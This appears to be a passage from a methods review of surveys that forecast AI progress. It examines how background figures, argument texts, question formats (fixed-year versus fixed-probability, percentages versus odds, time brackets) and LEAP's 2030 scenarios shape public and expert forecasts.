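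Because every respondent saw the same 2%, nobody can tell from LEAP's data how much the forecasts depended on it. A split ballot could. The organisers would show a random third of each group the 2% estimate, a third the 4.1% estimate and a third no figure, and label each estimate with the version of the study it came from, so as not to mislead anyone. They could then calculate

reliance = (median with 4.1% shown − median with 2% shown) ÷ (4.1 − 2).

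A result of 0 would mean that people ignored the figure, and a result of 1 would mean that they added points to it. If the experts had multiplied the figure, their result would be about 9.

People who saw no figure would probably give more scattered answers. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment on beliefs about US government debt in which showing respondents a past figure, or one from another country, reduced the spread of answers and the use of round numbers. But LEAP rewards accurate forecasts, so some people in this third group would look the figure up. According to one study in the review, paying for accuracy has much the same effect as telling people to search online.

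Asking the same people again a year later would not replace this experiment. If LEAP repeated the work-hours question with the 4.1% figure displayed, higher forecasts could come from the new baseline or from a year of news about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that LEAP's repeated surveys may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the first time to update answers from the first survey, on how much AI will affect society by 2040.

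### Measuring how far people move

Even a large shift in the split ballot would not prove that people had made a mistake. Anyone who learns that AI use is twice as high as they thought has good reason to raise their forecast. Economists start by measuring how far people move towards the information, using a weighted average:

new forecast = (1 − w) × prior forecast + w × information supplied.

The weight w, or learning rate, is how far a person moves from their prior forecast toward the information, as a share of the distance between the two. It is 0 for someone who ignores the information and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Rearranging the formula gives w = (new forecast − prior forecast) ÷ (information − prior forecast).

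In an invented example, respondents forecast the year in which AI will reach some milestone, and half of them then read that a panel of researchers expects it in 2040. Everyone answers again immediately and a month later. To keep the arithmetic simple, half of each group first answers 2030 and the other half 2050.

| Group | First answer | Straight away | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told 2040 | 2030 | 2034 | 2032 |
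| Told 2040 | 2050 | 2046 | 2048 |
| Told nothing | 2030 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Told nothing | 2050 | 2049 | 2049 |

Everyone who read the information moved four of the ten years towards 2040, which makes w 0.4. The averages don't show this effect, because they are 2040 in both groups at every stage. The control group, which read nothing, also moved one year towards 2040, perhaps because people think harder or correct a slip when they answer a second time. Subtracting this movement leaves 0.3 as the effect of the information. After a month, the same subtraction gives 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so a third of the effect remained.

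The control group removes the effect of answering twice, but the remaining 0.3 still mixes learning with anchoring and hints. A follow-up after a month helps to separate them. Haaland and colleagues treat anchoring on a number as short-lived, so the 0.1 that remains after a month is probably learning. Some of the 0.2 that disappeared may also have been learning, because people forget what they have learned. The follow-up therefore gives a minimum for learning.

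Researchers can improve on this simple design. Some present the follow-up as an unrelated survey, so that respondents have less reason to repeat an answer to be consistent or to please anyone. Some give the control group a different true figure instead of none, so that both groups have read a number and thought about the subject. To check directly for anchoring, researchers can show some respondents an irrelevant number, or ask for an answer in a different form from the information. For example, a person who has read "2040" cannot copy it when asked whether progress will be slow, moderate or fast.

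In real experiments, some of the effect of added information usually lasts. Haaland and colleagues report a study of expected house prices in which the learning rate fell from 0.18 to 0.13 over two months. When another team gave people a professional forecast of the risk of recession, the rate fell from 0.32 to 0.13 in two weeks. Both studies asked about the near future of the economy. The effect may fade more for AI milestones, as it did among Andre and colleagues' respondents who had no earlier expectation.

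The formula needs care when the information is a baseline value. The share of work hours in 2024 is not a rival forecast for 2030, so if someone lowers a 2030 forecast from 10% to 8% after seeing 2%, the formula's result of one quarter does not measure how far they accepted the information. It is better to ask people first what they think the current share is. A person who guessed 20% learns much more from the true figure than a person who guessed 3%. If the first person also revises their 2030 forecast much more, that points to learning, because anchoring alone would pull both people toward the number whatever they had believed about the present.

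### Arguments about AI risk

Surveys can also give respondents arguments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, including 500 in the main poll. Respondents gave the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will drive humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered. They did not forecast dates.

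They then read one of eleven texts, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their probability again. One argument, as worded in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to control the future. The first counterargument is that AI may not tend to have bad goals. One of the eleven texts was a control, which was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but contained only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

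In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 respondents, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts left out the counterarguments in the second and fourth polls, and probabilities rose overall. The main poll also had no counterarguments, and 20% of respondents raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Excluding the control text, the average increase was about 1.3% (presumably percentage points).

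AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy" and did not analyse the data carefully. A rough calculation suggests that the fall with counterarguments is better established than the rise without them, despite the tiny sample. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as the 21 to 7 in the counterarguments poll would occur about once in 80 polls, and one as uneven as the main poll's, roughly 100 to 75, about once in 15. But AI Impacts tested the versions of the text in separate polls instead of assigning them at random within one, so differences between the people in each poll could have contributed to the results.

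It is also doubtful how much of the change in participants' probabilities came from learning. The text about music production ranked third-highest for being compelling but was among the three least effective at raising probabilities, ranking third from last. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their probability from 26% to 0%.

The argument from expert opinion, which was that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction, was the least effective at raising probabilities. Respondents' probabilities had a mean of 24% and a median of 11% before they read anything, so most were already above 5%. A reader commenting on the post suggested that respondents had moved towards the 5% example. In the weighted-average formula, someone who starts at 24% and gives the 5% a weight of 0.1 ends up at 22.1%. Such a shift could be a sensible response to learning what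 experts think, or anchoring.

The same thing could easily happen in a timeline survey. Respondents might read an argument that human-level AI is close, along with a statement that researchers expect it by 2047. Anyone who had been thinking of 2035 would then have a reason to give a later date, even if the argument was persuasive.

AI Impacts also varied how people entered their probability. Some typed it in a text box, some used a slider and some chose from buttons showing ranges. Before reading any argument, people who used the buttons gave substantially lower probabilities than the others. AI Impacts thinks this was because two of the buttons were "<1%" and "1–5%", which drew attention to low answers and made them seem more acceptable.

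Respondents with a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, than those with buttons or text boxes. It is hard to hit the same number twice on a slider, so some of these people had probably not changed their minds. Respondents with buttons changed their answers about as often as those with text boxes, which surprised AI Impacts because a single button could cover 5% to 25% and so miss smaller changes. The counts of people who moved up or down therefore partly depend on how they entered their answers, and a fair test of an argument has to use the same method for everyone being compared.

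### Whether to inform respondents at all

One reason to supply background is that people know little about what they are asked to forecast. Someone who has just heard of FrontierMath cannot forecast its scores without knowing roughly what the current scores are. Supplying a figure also gives everyone the same starting point, so differences between forecasts are more likely to reflect different views of AI's future than different guesses about the current figure.

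The objection is that people who have read the background are no longer typical of the public. After one screen of text, LEAP's respondents know more about FrontierMath than almost anyone else, and weighting their answers cannot undo the effect of what they have read. Most of them were also unusual before they read it, because they had been keen participants in earlier research.

The question's writer also has to choose which facts to include. If LEAP had quoted only o3-mini's scores, respondents would have had a much lower impression of AI's mathematical ability than the 19% figure gave them, even though the scores were accurate. The AI Impacts polls suggest that whether to include the other side of an argument matters at least as much.

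Whether respondents should be briefed depends on what the forecast is for. GovAI says that public opinion will shape both where AI policy should go and where it will go. Predicting where policy will go requires knowing what people believe now, including their mistakes, because they will vote and choose careers based on those beliefs. A briefed sample gives the wrong answer for that purpose. For deciding where policy should go, or for making an accurate forecast, there is little reason to prefer a guess to a considered view. LEAP's public results suit these uses because they record what interested Americans predict after reading a page of facts. They are weaker evidence of what Americans in general expect.

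The objection does not apply to definitions and the main resolution rules, which respondents need whatever the forecast is for. The choice is about whether to add figures and arguments, though a figure can sometimes clarify the question too. A respondent who is asked about the share of work hours that AI assists might think of the share of workers who have ever used AI, which is far higher. They would realise their mistake if the question included a baseline value of a few per cent.

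Survey designers can ask a question both with and without background information, either by briefing a random half of the sample or by asking everyone before and after a briefing. Answers given without the briefing show what the public currently expects, and the difference between the two sets of answers shows how the briefing changed forecasts. Asking twice takes longer, and some people will stick to their first number to avoid looking inconsistent, so a random split is better when the sample is large enough.

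Whether a survey gives respondents background facts also affects how to interpret a gap between public and expert forecasts. When LEAP briefs both groups, any remaining gap is a disagreement between people who have read the same facts. The gap in Zhang and Dafoe's comparison also reflects whatever the researchers knew about the state of AI that the public did not.

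## How the answer is collected: years, probabilities, odds and time brackets

Two people with the same milestone in mind, the same background facts and the same view of the future can still end up with different dates in the results because one was asked for a year and the other for a percentage.

### One forecast asked two ways

Most timeline surveys use fixed-year or fixed-probability questions. In a fixed-year question, respondents estimate how likely the milestone is to arrive by a given year. In a fixed-probability question, they are given a probability, such as 50%, and estimate the year by which the milestone is that likely to have arrived.

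Imagine asking someone called Maria when AI will write a bestselling novel. In reply to fixed-year questions, she gives it a 20% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 86% within 50. In reply to fixed-probability questions, she puts the 10% point about 7 years away, the 50% point 20 years away and the 90% point 60 years away. The two sets of answers look different, but they all lie on one curve, which gives the probability F(t) that the milestone has arrived within t years:

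F(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (20 ÷ t)²).

A cumulative probability curve shows the probability that an event will have happened by each year. It can rise or stay level but never fall, since an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. In a fixed-year question, respondents give the probability for a stated year, while in a fixed-probability question they give the year in which the curve reaches a stated probability. Someone whose answers are consistent will give points on the same curve in response to both kinds of question.

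The median answers of a group should do so too. If the median probability for 2050 is 50%, then half the group thinks the milestone is at least 50% likely by 2050. Those people would name 2050 or an earlier year if asked for the 50% point, so the group's median year is also 2050. If researchers randomly give half of a sample each version, the two halves should therefore trace the same curve, apart from chance differences, however much people disagree with each other. (This does not hold for averages.)

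In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) call the two versions logically equivalent, but they found that the version affected AI researchers' answers to every forecasting question in their 2016 survey. It also affected answers in their pilot studies.

In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues gave each researcher either fixed-year or fixed-probability questions for the whole survey. The forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years (2057) with fixed-year questions and after 17 years (2040) with fixed-probability questions. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast since 2022, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

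The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* found timelines 57% shorter with fixed-probability questions than with fixed-year questions. A fixed-year forecast of 40 years would therefore correspond to a fixed-probability forecast of about 17 years. The version of the question was the only factor with a statistically significant effect in an analysis that also covered the researchers' backgrounds and other features of the survey.

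Nobody has established why this happens. The years listed in a fixed-year question may suggest to respondents that a wait of 50 years is normal, while people who must supply a year themselves may not think beyond their own careers. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which version is more accurate, and they weight the two equally.

### The public's answers about AI with subjective experience

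In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues put both versions of the question to 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked when an AI system with subjective experience would exist, meaning one that perceives and feels things from its own point of view. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
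| Probability that it exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The top three rows come from people who answered fixed-year questions, and the bottom three from people who answered fixed-probability questions. The two sets of rows clearly do not fit one curve at the upper end. Among the public, half the sample gave a 60% chance by 2100, while the other half gave a 90% chance by 2075.

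It is harder to tell whether the versions disagree about the 50% point, because nobody in the fixed-year half named a year for it. Their 50% point must lie between 2034 and 2100. A straight line between their two answers reaches 50% in about 2071 for the researchers and 2078 for the public, more than two decades after the 2050 that both groups gave when asked directly. A log-logistic curve, the type that describes Maria's forecast, rises quickly at first and then levels off, so when fitted to the same answers it reaches 50% earlier, in about 2055 for the researchers and 2063 for the public.

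Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and compared the 50% points. They found no statistically significant difference between the versions (p = 0.88), or between the researchers and the public (p = 0.38), so the straight lines probably exaggerate the effect. In the surveys about HLMI, fixed-probability questions roughly halved the predicted wait, but the milestone and the years listed were different.

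The comparison between versions combines researchers and the public, so it could miss an effect that appears in only one group. The medians give little reason to think that the public is much more sensitive to the version around the 50% point, since both groups moved in the same direction and the estimated size of the shift depends on the curve used. At the upper end, the public looks more doubtful than the researchers when asked about 2100, but names an earlier year when asked when the chance will reach 90%.

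A likely explanation, offered by Dreksler and colleagues, is that people answering fixed-probability questions could not choose "never". When asked separately how likely it was that AI would never have subjective experience, the public gave a median answer of 25% and researchers gave 10%. Anyone who puts the chance of "never" above 10% cannot truthfully name a year by which the probability reaches 90%. At least half the public was in this position, but they still had to name one.

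The chance of "never" also affects the 50% point. If n is that chance and G(t) is the curve for someone who assumes that the event will happen eventually, then

F(t) = (1 − n) × G(t).

Suppose Maria's original curve, G, describes when AI will write a bestseller if it ever does, and she also sees a 25% chance that it never will. She should name 28 years for a 50% chance, but if she forgets about "never" because the question does not mention it, she will say 20. A fixed-year question makes this mistake less likely, since a doubter can give a low percentage for every year. Forgetting about "never" could therefore explain part of the effect among researchers. The oversight would have to be large to explain all of it, because on a curve like Maria's, it halves the number of years given only if the forgotten chance is 37.5%.

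Respondents also guessed what others had forecast. Both groups tended to guess dates earlier than the actual medians, although each group guessed its own dates accurately in the fixed-probability version. These guesses measure what people think others believe, so they should be left out of comparisons of the forecasts.

### Which version works better for lay respondents

Timeline forecasts take decades to check, but researchers can compare the formats on questions that resolve within weeks. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online and asked them to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, respondents divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the other, which is similar to the fixed-probability question, they gave a value for each of five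 probabilities from 5% to 95%.

Accuracy in one survey predicted accuracy in a later one better when people answered in the fixed-probability format. The correlation between their accuracy scores in the two surveys was 0.58, compared with 0.26 when they divided up percentages. Scores from three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy for the fixed-probability format and 17% for the other. But some respondents misunderstood the fixed-probability format and entered values that fell, or rose and then fell, as the probability increased, which is impossible on a cumulative curve.

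These results show that the fixed-probability format is better for finding skilled forecasters, but not that it makes a whole sample's median more accurate. Exchange-rate questions also have no equivalent of the answer "never", which seems to cause much of the trouble when people forecast dates.

Respondents can also enter an entire probability distribution through a graphical interface, one of the methods Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) tested in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*. They controlled the information each participant saw, so that every question had a right answer. They found that lay people can judge the likelihood of different outcomes very accurately, but that their accuracy depends strongly on how researchers ask.

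### Turning probabilities into a date

Zhang and Dafoe asked the American public only fixed-year questions about HLMI and calculated their 2026 date for even odds from the answers. The median respondent gave a 54% chance within 10 years and an 88% chance within 50, so even odds must come a little before the 10-year mark. Estimating how much before requires fitting a curve.

The log-logistic curve is the easiest to work out by hand. If m is the number of years to even odds, it says that

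F(t) ÷ (1 − F(t)) = (t ÷ m)^k.

The left-hand side is the odds that the milestone has arrived, which are 54 ÷ 46, or 1.17, at 10 years and 88 ÷ 12, or 7.33, at 50 years. The odds grow by a factor of 6.25 while the time grows by a factor of 5, so k is log 6.25 ÷ log 5, or about 1.14. Substituting k into the equation at 10 years gives m = 10 ÷ 1.17^(1 ÷ 1.14), or about 8.7 years, which is late 2026 when counted from 2018. The same curve gives 72% at 20 years, close to the median respondent's answer of 70%.

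Fitting other curves to these answers gives different dates. The table includes the gamma curve, which AI Impacts and Zhang and Dafoe used, and a curve that assumes the same chance of arrival every year.

| Curve | Fitted to | Years to even odds | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Both answers | 8.2 | 2026 |
| Log-logistic | Both answers | 8.7 | 2026 |
| Same chance every year | 10-year answer | 8.9 | 2026 |
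| Same chance every year | 50-year answer | 16.3 | 2034 |

The choice of curve hardly matters when one of the answers is already close to 50%, as the 10-year answer was. The last row shows the result if the survey had asked only about a distant year. The curve would then have to span a long gap without answers, and its shape would largely determine the date.

How "don't know" answers are treated matters more here than the choice between the gamma and log-logistic curves, which changes the wait by only half a year. Zhang and Dafoe filled in an average for the respondents who gave those answers. Without it, the median 10-year answer is 50%, so any curve that passes through that point gives a date of 2028.

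These calculations start from the median answers. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, Zhang and Dafoe instead used the method from the 2016 survey of researchers, which fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. *Forecasting AI Progress* combines the curves differently, taking the median of each of their two parameters (shape and scale) across all respondents and drawing one curve from the results.

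An invented example with three forecasters shows how the methods differ. Their curves have the same shape as Maria's, but reach 50% after 5, 20 and 80 years. The table shows how many years it takes for the group's forecast to reach each probability.

| Method | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 3 | 20 | 130 |
| Take the median parameters | 7 | 20 | 60 |

Averaging the probabilities gives a flatter curve because it turns disagreement between people into uncertainty about the date. The earliest forecast moves the 10% point earlier, and the latest forecast moves the 90% point later. The two methods give the same 50% point here only because the early and late forecasts balance. If the middle forecaster's 50% point were 8 years instead of 20, the median method would give 8 years and averaging the probabilities would give 11.

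The real data follow this pattern. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a steeper curve with median parameters, but almost the same 50% date for the 2019 survey with either method. For the 2016 survey of researchers, the median method gives 2058, while AI Impacts now reports 2061. When Grace and colleagues made minor changes to their code and data cleaning, the 2022 survey's date also moved, from 2059 to 2060.

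The gamma curve also can't represent the view that a milestone will never happen, because it always reaches 100% eventually. A respondent who gives a 5% chance within 50 years and privately thinks the milestone is impossible gets a curve on which it arrives after several centuries. *Forecasting AI Progress* says this probably partly explains its steep curves, and advises caution about their distant ends.

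When a survey uses both versions of the question, its published date depends on how the answers are combined. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI, 2047, comes from giving equal weight to the curves from the two halves of the sample, which reach 50% in 2040 and 2057. Zhang and Dafoe compared their fixed-year public date with a researchers' date that combined both versions. Researchers give later dates when asked fixed-year questions, so using only those answers would probably have widened the gap with the public.

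### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of a response format on a forecast about AI comes from questions about human extinction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to Bridget Williams and the institute, the organisers also surveyed college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, on some of the same questions.

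When the 912 graduates answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then asked the same people to fill in the X in "1 in X", on a form that listed ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

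Five per cent is 1 in 20, so the new estimate of extinction risk was 750,000 times lower. The estimate for AI-caused extinction was 600,000 times lower. A change in people's views about the future can't plausibly explain drops that large.

The institute replaced percentages with odds and added the list of examples at the same time. Ezra Karger of the institute discusses both changes in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks that people who give a low percentage often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If he is right, the examples taught them how to express a belief they already held. As an example of the problem, he recalls a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction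 at about 15%.

An example can help people estimate a small probability. Karger's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He put the correct figure at around 1 in 50,000.

But examples can also act as anchors. In a further survey, the institute removed the least likely events from its list, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger says they may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or may have meant only that the risk was very low. Either way, an answer of "1 in 30 million" is not good evidence that the respondent believes the risk is 1 in 30 million rather than, for example, 1 in 3 million.

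To separate the effects of the two changes, the institute would need four randomly assigned groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples. The scale could well matter on its own. Psychologists who asked about other rare hazards found that answers differed greatly between a "1 in X" scale and an "X in 100,000" scale, even when respondents saw comparison risks.

These effects should be largest for very small probabilities. Most people answer in whole percentages, so someone who thinks an event is possible but extremely unlikely has little choice but to say 0% or 1%. Rethink Priorities found something like this when it asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, although the median was about 15%. The "1 in X" scale lets people give much smaller probabilities, because each zero they add to X divides the probability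 by ten.

Asking for odds instead of percentages has much less room to change answers in the middle of the scale. A probability of 50% is 1 in 2, familiar from coin tosses, and 33% is 1 in 3. Asking for odds is therefore unlikely to change the median forecast for HLMI within 10 years much. It could matter for questions about very near dates or very unlikely milestones. If many respondents write "2%" for an event next year when they mean "no", a curve through their answers will start too high.

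*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, cites the factor of 750,000 as proof that wording can distort the answers to LEAP, the institute's later survey. One of LEAP's authors replied that the post confuses the problem of measuring low probabilities with the effects of phrasing in general. That objection holds for most timeline questions, which concern much larger probabilities, but other features of LEAP's questions could still distort the answers.

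It is also unclear how far the effect extends to experts. Karger said in his interview that the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. In a comment under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee predicted a smaller effect, because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a factor of 750,000 could shrink a lot and still leave a large difference.

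### Time brackets, "never" and answers of 50%

Many polls ask respondents to choose from a list of periods, such as "in the next 10 years" or "in more than 20 years", instead of giving a number. Respondents can answer quickly and need little skill with probability, but these brackets produce a different kind of result, which is easy to misread.

The polling firm Public First reports that 55% of Americans believe AI will reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s. This is a share of people, not a probability, so a respondent who is certain it will happen in 2030 counts the same as one who thinks arrival by 2039 is slightly more likely than not. The figure implies that the median respondent expects human-level AI before 2040, but it doesn't measure how sure that person is.

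If the last bracket in the list is open-ended, researchers can't tell how distant the dates in it are. "More than 20 years" could mean 21 years or 2,000. Researchers can still calculate a median if it falls in an earlier bracket, but they can't calculate an average, or a 90% point for people who mostly chose the last bracket.

When a poll offers "never" as an answer, the median forecast can turn out not to be a date. In the Swedish survey from 2024, 28.3% of respondents gave a period for machines that can do all types of jobs. The median among these people was about 11 years, assuming that answers were spread evenly within each bracket. But more than 70% of all respondents gave no date, so the median respondent did not expect the machines at all. Either result could appear in a headline as "the median forecast". If the survey had forced everyone to choose a period, doubters would have had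 to pick the last bracket or make up a date, which would have produced a third figure.

"Never" and "don't know" also have to be separate options, because someone who is sure that machines will never do every job has a forecast, unlike someone who has no idea. Yam told 80,000 Hours that "not sure" can attract around a fifth of respondents on some of Pew's AI questions. When a form doesn't offer this choice, many of these people will still answer, often saying "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea.

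An answer of 50% can therefore be either a forecast that the event is as likely as not or a way of declining to forecast. In a fixed-year survey, the second kind of answer distorts the date. Someone who says 50% for "within 10 years" because they have no idea is counted as expecting even odds in exactly 10 years. If the shortest period on the form were 5 years, the same answer would count as a forecast of even odds in 5 years.

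This could have affected the public's date for HLMI. Zhang and Dafoe's "don't know" option will have removed some of these answers. Among the remaining respondents, the median 10-year answer is in the "40–60%" range, the middle option on the form. Some of the people who chose it surely meant it, but if enough of them were only picking the middle option, the date came out as 2026 partly because the first question was about 10 years.

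The layout of the form can reduce how often people answer 50%. In an experiment on health risks, people gave fewer answers of 50%, and also of 0% and 100%, when they marked a point on a line than when they typed a number. The improvement was greatest among people less comfortable with numbers. Surveys can also ask everyone who answers 50% whether they think the chances are equal or are unsure.

Fixed-probability questions avoid the problem because they already state the 50%. People who are unsure give round years instead. The public's median years in Dreksler and colleagues' survey were 2030, 2050 and 2075, and the researchers' were 2030, 2050 and 2100. The true medians are unlikely to all end in 0 or 5. A rounding error of a few years matters little for a forecast of 2100, but it can be half of the time remaining in a forecast of 2030.

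### Asking about change

Some polls ask about the direction of change, such as whether AI will get better or worse at something. Answering properly means judging both the present and the future and then comparing them, though the question looks easier than one about a date. People often stop after judging the present.

In *Partisan bias, attribute substitution, and the benefits of an indirect format* (2025), Comerford and Soll tested this with questions about the US economy. In April 2012, when the economy was weak but recovering, they randomly assigned 518 Americans to one of two formats. In the direct format, respondents said whether the country's finances would get better or worse over the next year and whether they had improved over the past year. In the indirect format, respondents rated the country's finances a year ago, now and a year from now, and the researchers worked out the direction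 of change from the ratings.

| Question and format | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, direct | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Next year, indirect | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Past year, direct | 24% | 23% | 53% |
| Past year, indirect | 44% | 39% | 17% |

When asked directly, more than half of respondents said that things had got worse over the past year, but only 17% gave ratings that implied this when asked indirectly. Unemployment had fallen from 9% to 8.2% over that year and fell again to 7.5% in the next, so the indirect answers were closer to the facts.

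Comerford and Soll explain the difference by attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. When asked whether the economy is improving, they answer whether it is good. Political loyalty makes this worse, because supporters of the party in power tend to rate everything about the economy more highly. In the indirect format, the researcher subtracts one rating from the other, which removes a person's bias if it raises both ratings by the same amount. Across their studies, this format produced smaller differences between Democrats and Republicans.

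People could easily make the same substitution with AI. A respondent who finds today's chatbots impressive might say AI will soon match people at most work, and one who has just received a silly answer might say it won't. Neither has considered how fast AI is improving. A survey could instead ask how much of people's work AI can do now and how much it will be able to do in 2030 and 2040.

However, subtraction would remove less of the bias from a timeline than from a trend, because the date depends on the starting point as well as the speed. Suppose two people expect AI to gain 5 points a year on a scale where 100 means matching humans at all work. One rates today's AI at 80 and the other at 40, so the first expects AI to reach 100 in 4 years and the second in 12. Researchers who collect these ratings can at least see why the dates differ, which they couldn't do if they asked only for the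 year.

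## Scenario descriptions and questions about what a panel will say

Researchers can check a forecast of a benchmark score against a published result, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition or accepted measure. Questions about AGI, or about AI progress in general, need another way to decide what happened.

Measured milestones can also go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's respondents how long a software task AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The best result at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research group METR, which runs the benchmark, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

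One alternative is to describe a whole future in prose and ask how closely reality will match it. Another is to have a panel decide later what happened, which is called intersubjective resolution. LEAP's first survey, in 2025, combined the two in a question about AI progress by 2030.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Murphy and colleagues print the scenarios in full, which takes more than two pages. The table summarises part of them.

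| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a major prize |
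| Self-driving cars | Not fully autonomous | Go anywhere a human driver can | Also go off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts if some AI system can do the task about as reliably as a professional in 2025 and costs no more than that professional's pay for the same time.

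Respondents estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress", rather than giving the probability of each scenario. In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel which scenario best matches progress so far. If the panel no longer exists or has changed a lot, the institute will recruit another with the same mix of fields: 40% computer science, 35% policy, 15% industry and 10% economics.

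The instructions also asked respondents to select the scenario that "best represents your views", even if they expected slow progress in some abilities and fast progress in others. This is a different task from the question, which asked them to predict how other people will choose.

On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The public's average for rapid progress was 26%, and the superforecasters' was 14%.

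### Is the slow scenario slow enough?

In November 2025, a few days after the results came out, Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*. Bouchard argued that even the slow scenario describes AI that is close to AGI, because it can do much of the work of a software engineer, research assistant or travel agent. Respondents had no option for less progress than this, so they might have anchored on the slow scenario as the least that could reasonably happen and given too much weight to faster progress.

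By contrast, Murphy and colleagues' summary of the results describes the same scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". Connacher Murphy, the lead author, says some respondents thought that AI had already reached it.

People who disagree about what AI can do today will also disagree about how much progress a given description represents. One commenter on Bouchard's post suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025, and asking separately about current abilities. Murphy replied that the team had tested versions with a section on current abilities, but that longer questions tire respondents, which causes other errors.

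Some parts of the slow scenario look less ambitious now than they did in 2025. The Mythos preview completed 80% of three-hour software tasks, so it can probably complete about half of eight-hour tasks, though paid jobs are often messier than benchmark tasks. Household robots are a better example for Bouchard, who pointed out in December 2025 that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect them until mid-2032. But that comparison depends on how capable a robot has to be, because robots in the slow scenario can be slow and need help.

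Murphy defended the question in the comments but noted that forum posts by the institute's staff are not its official position. He argued that "best matching" covers futures outside the three descriptions, since slow progress would still be the closest match if AI stopped improving tomorrow. He added that covering every possibility would take many more scenarios, and that LEAP has other questions for extreme outcomes.

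In one of these, respondents use the "Technological Richter Scale", devised by the writer Nate Silver, to give probabilities for how much AI will affect society by 2040. The scale runs from a commercially successful invention, such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to an event comparable to the rise of humans. LEAP does not plan to settle this question, because the answer is a matter of opinion. It offered prizes for the most thoughtful explanations instead of for accuracy.

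Murphy is right that "best matching" gives everyone a valid answer, but the choice of scenarios can still influence respondents. When people divide 100% among several options, they tend towards equal shares, so adding a fourth scenario in which AI stalls would probably reduce the share for rapid progress. The labels may influence people too. A member of the public who doesn't know what AI can do in 2025 can't judge whether a robot that loads dishwashers is a small advance or a large one, but can infer from the heading "slow progress" that the designers think it is small.

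Other organisations have chosen different scenarios for the same year. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has four types, in which progress stalls at about today's level, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, and in the first, "Slow Burn", AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Slow Burn also includes limited adoption, so a respondent who expects AI to improve quickly could still choose it because they expect companies to be cautious. LEAP avoids this problem by telling respondents to ignore adoption.

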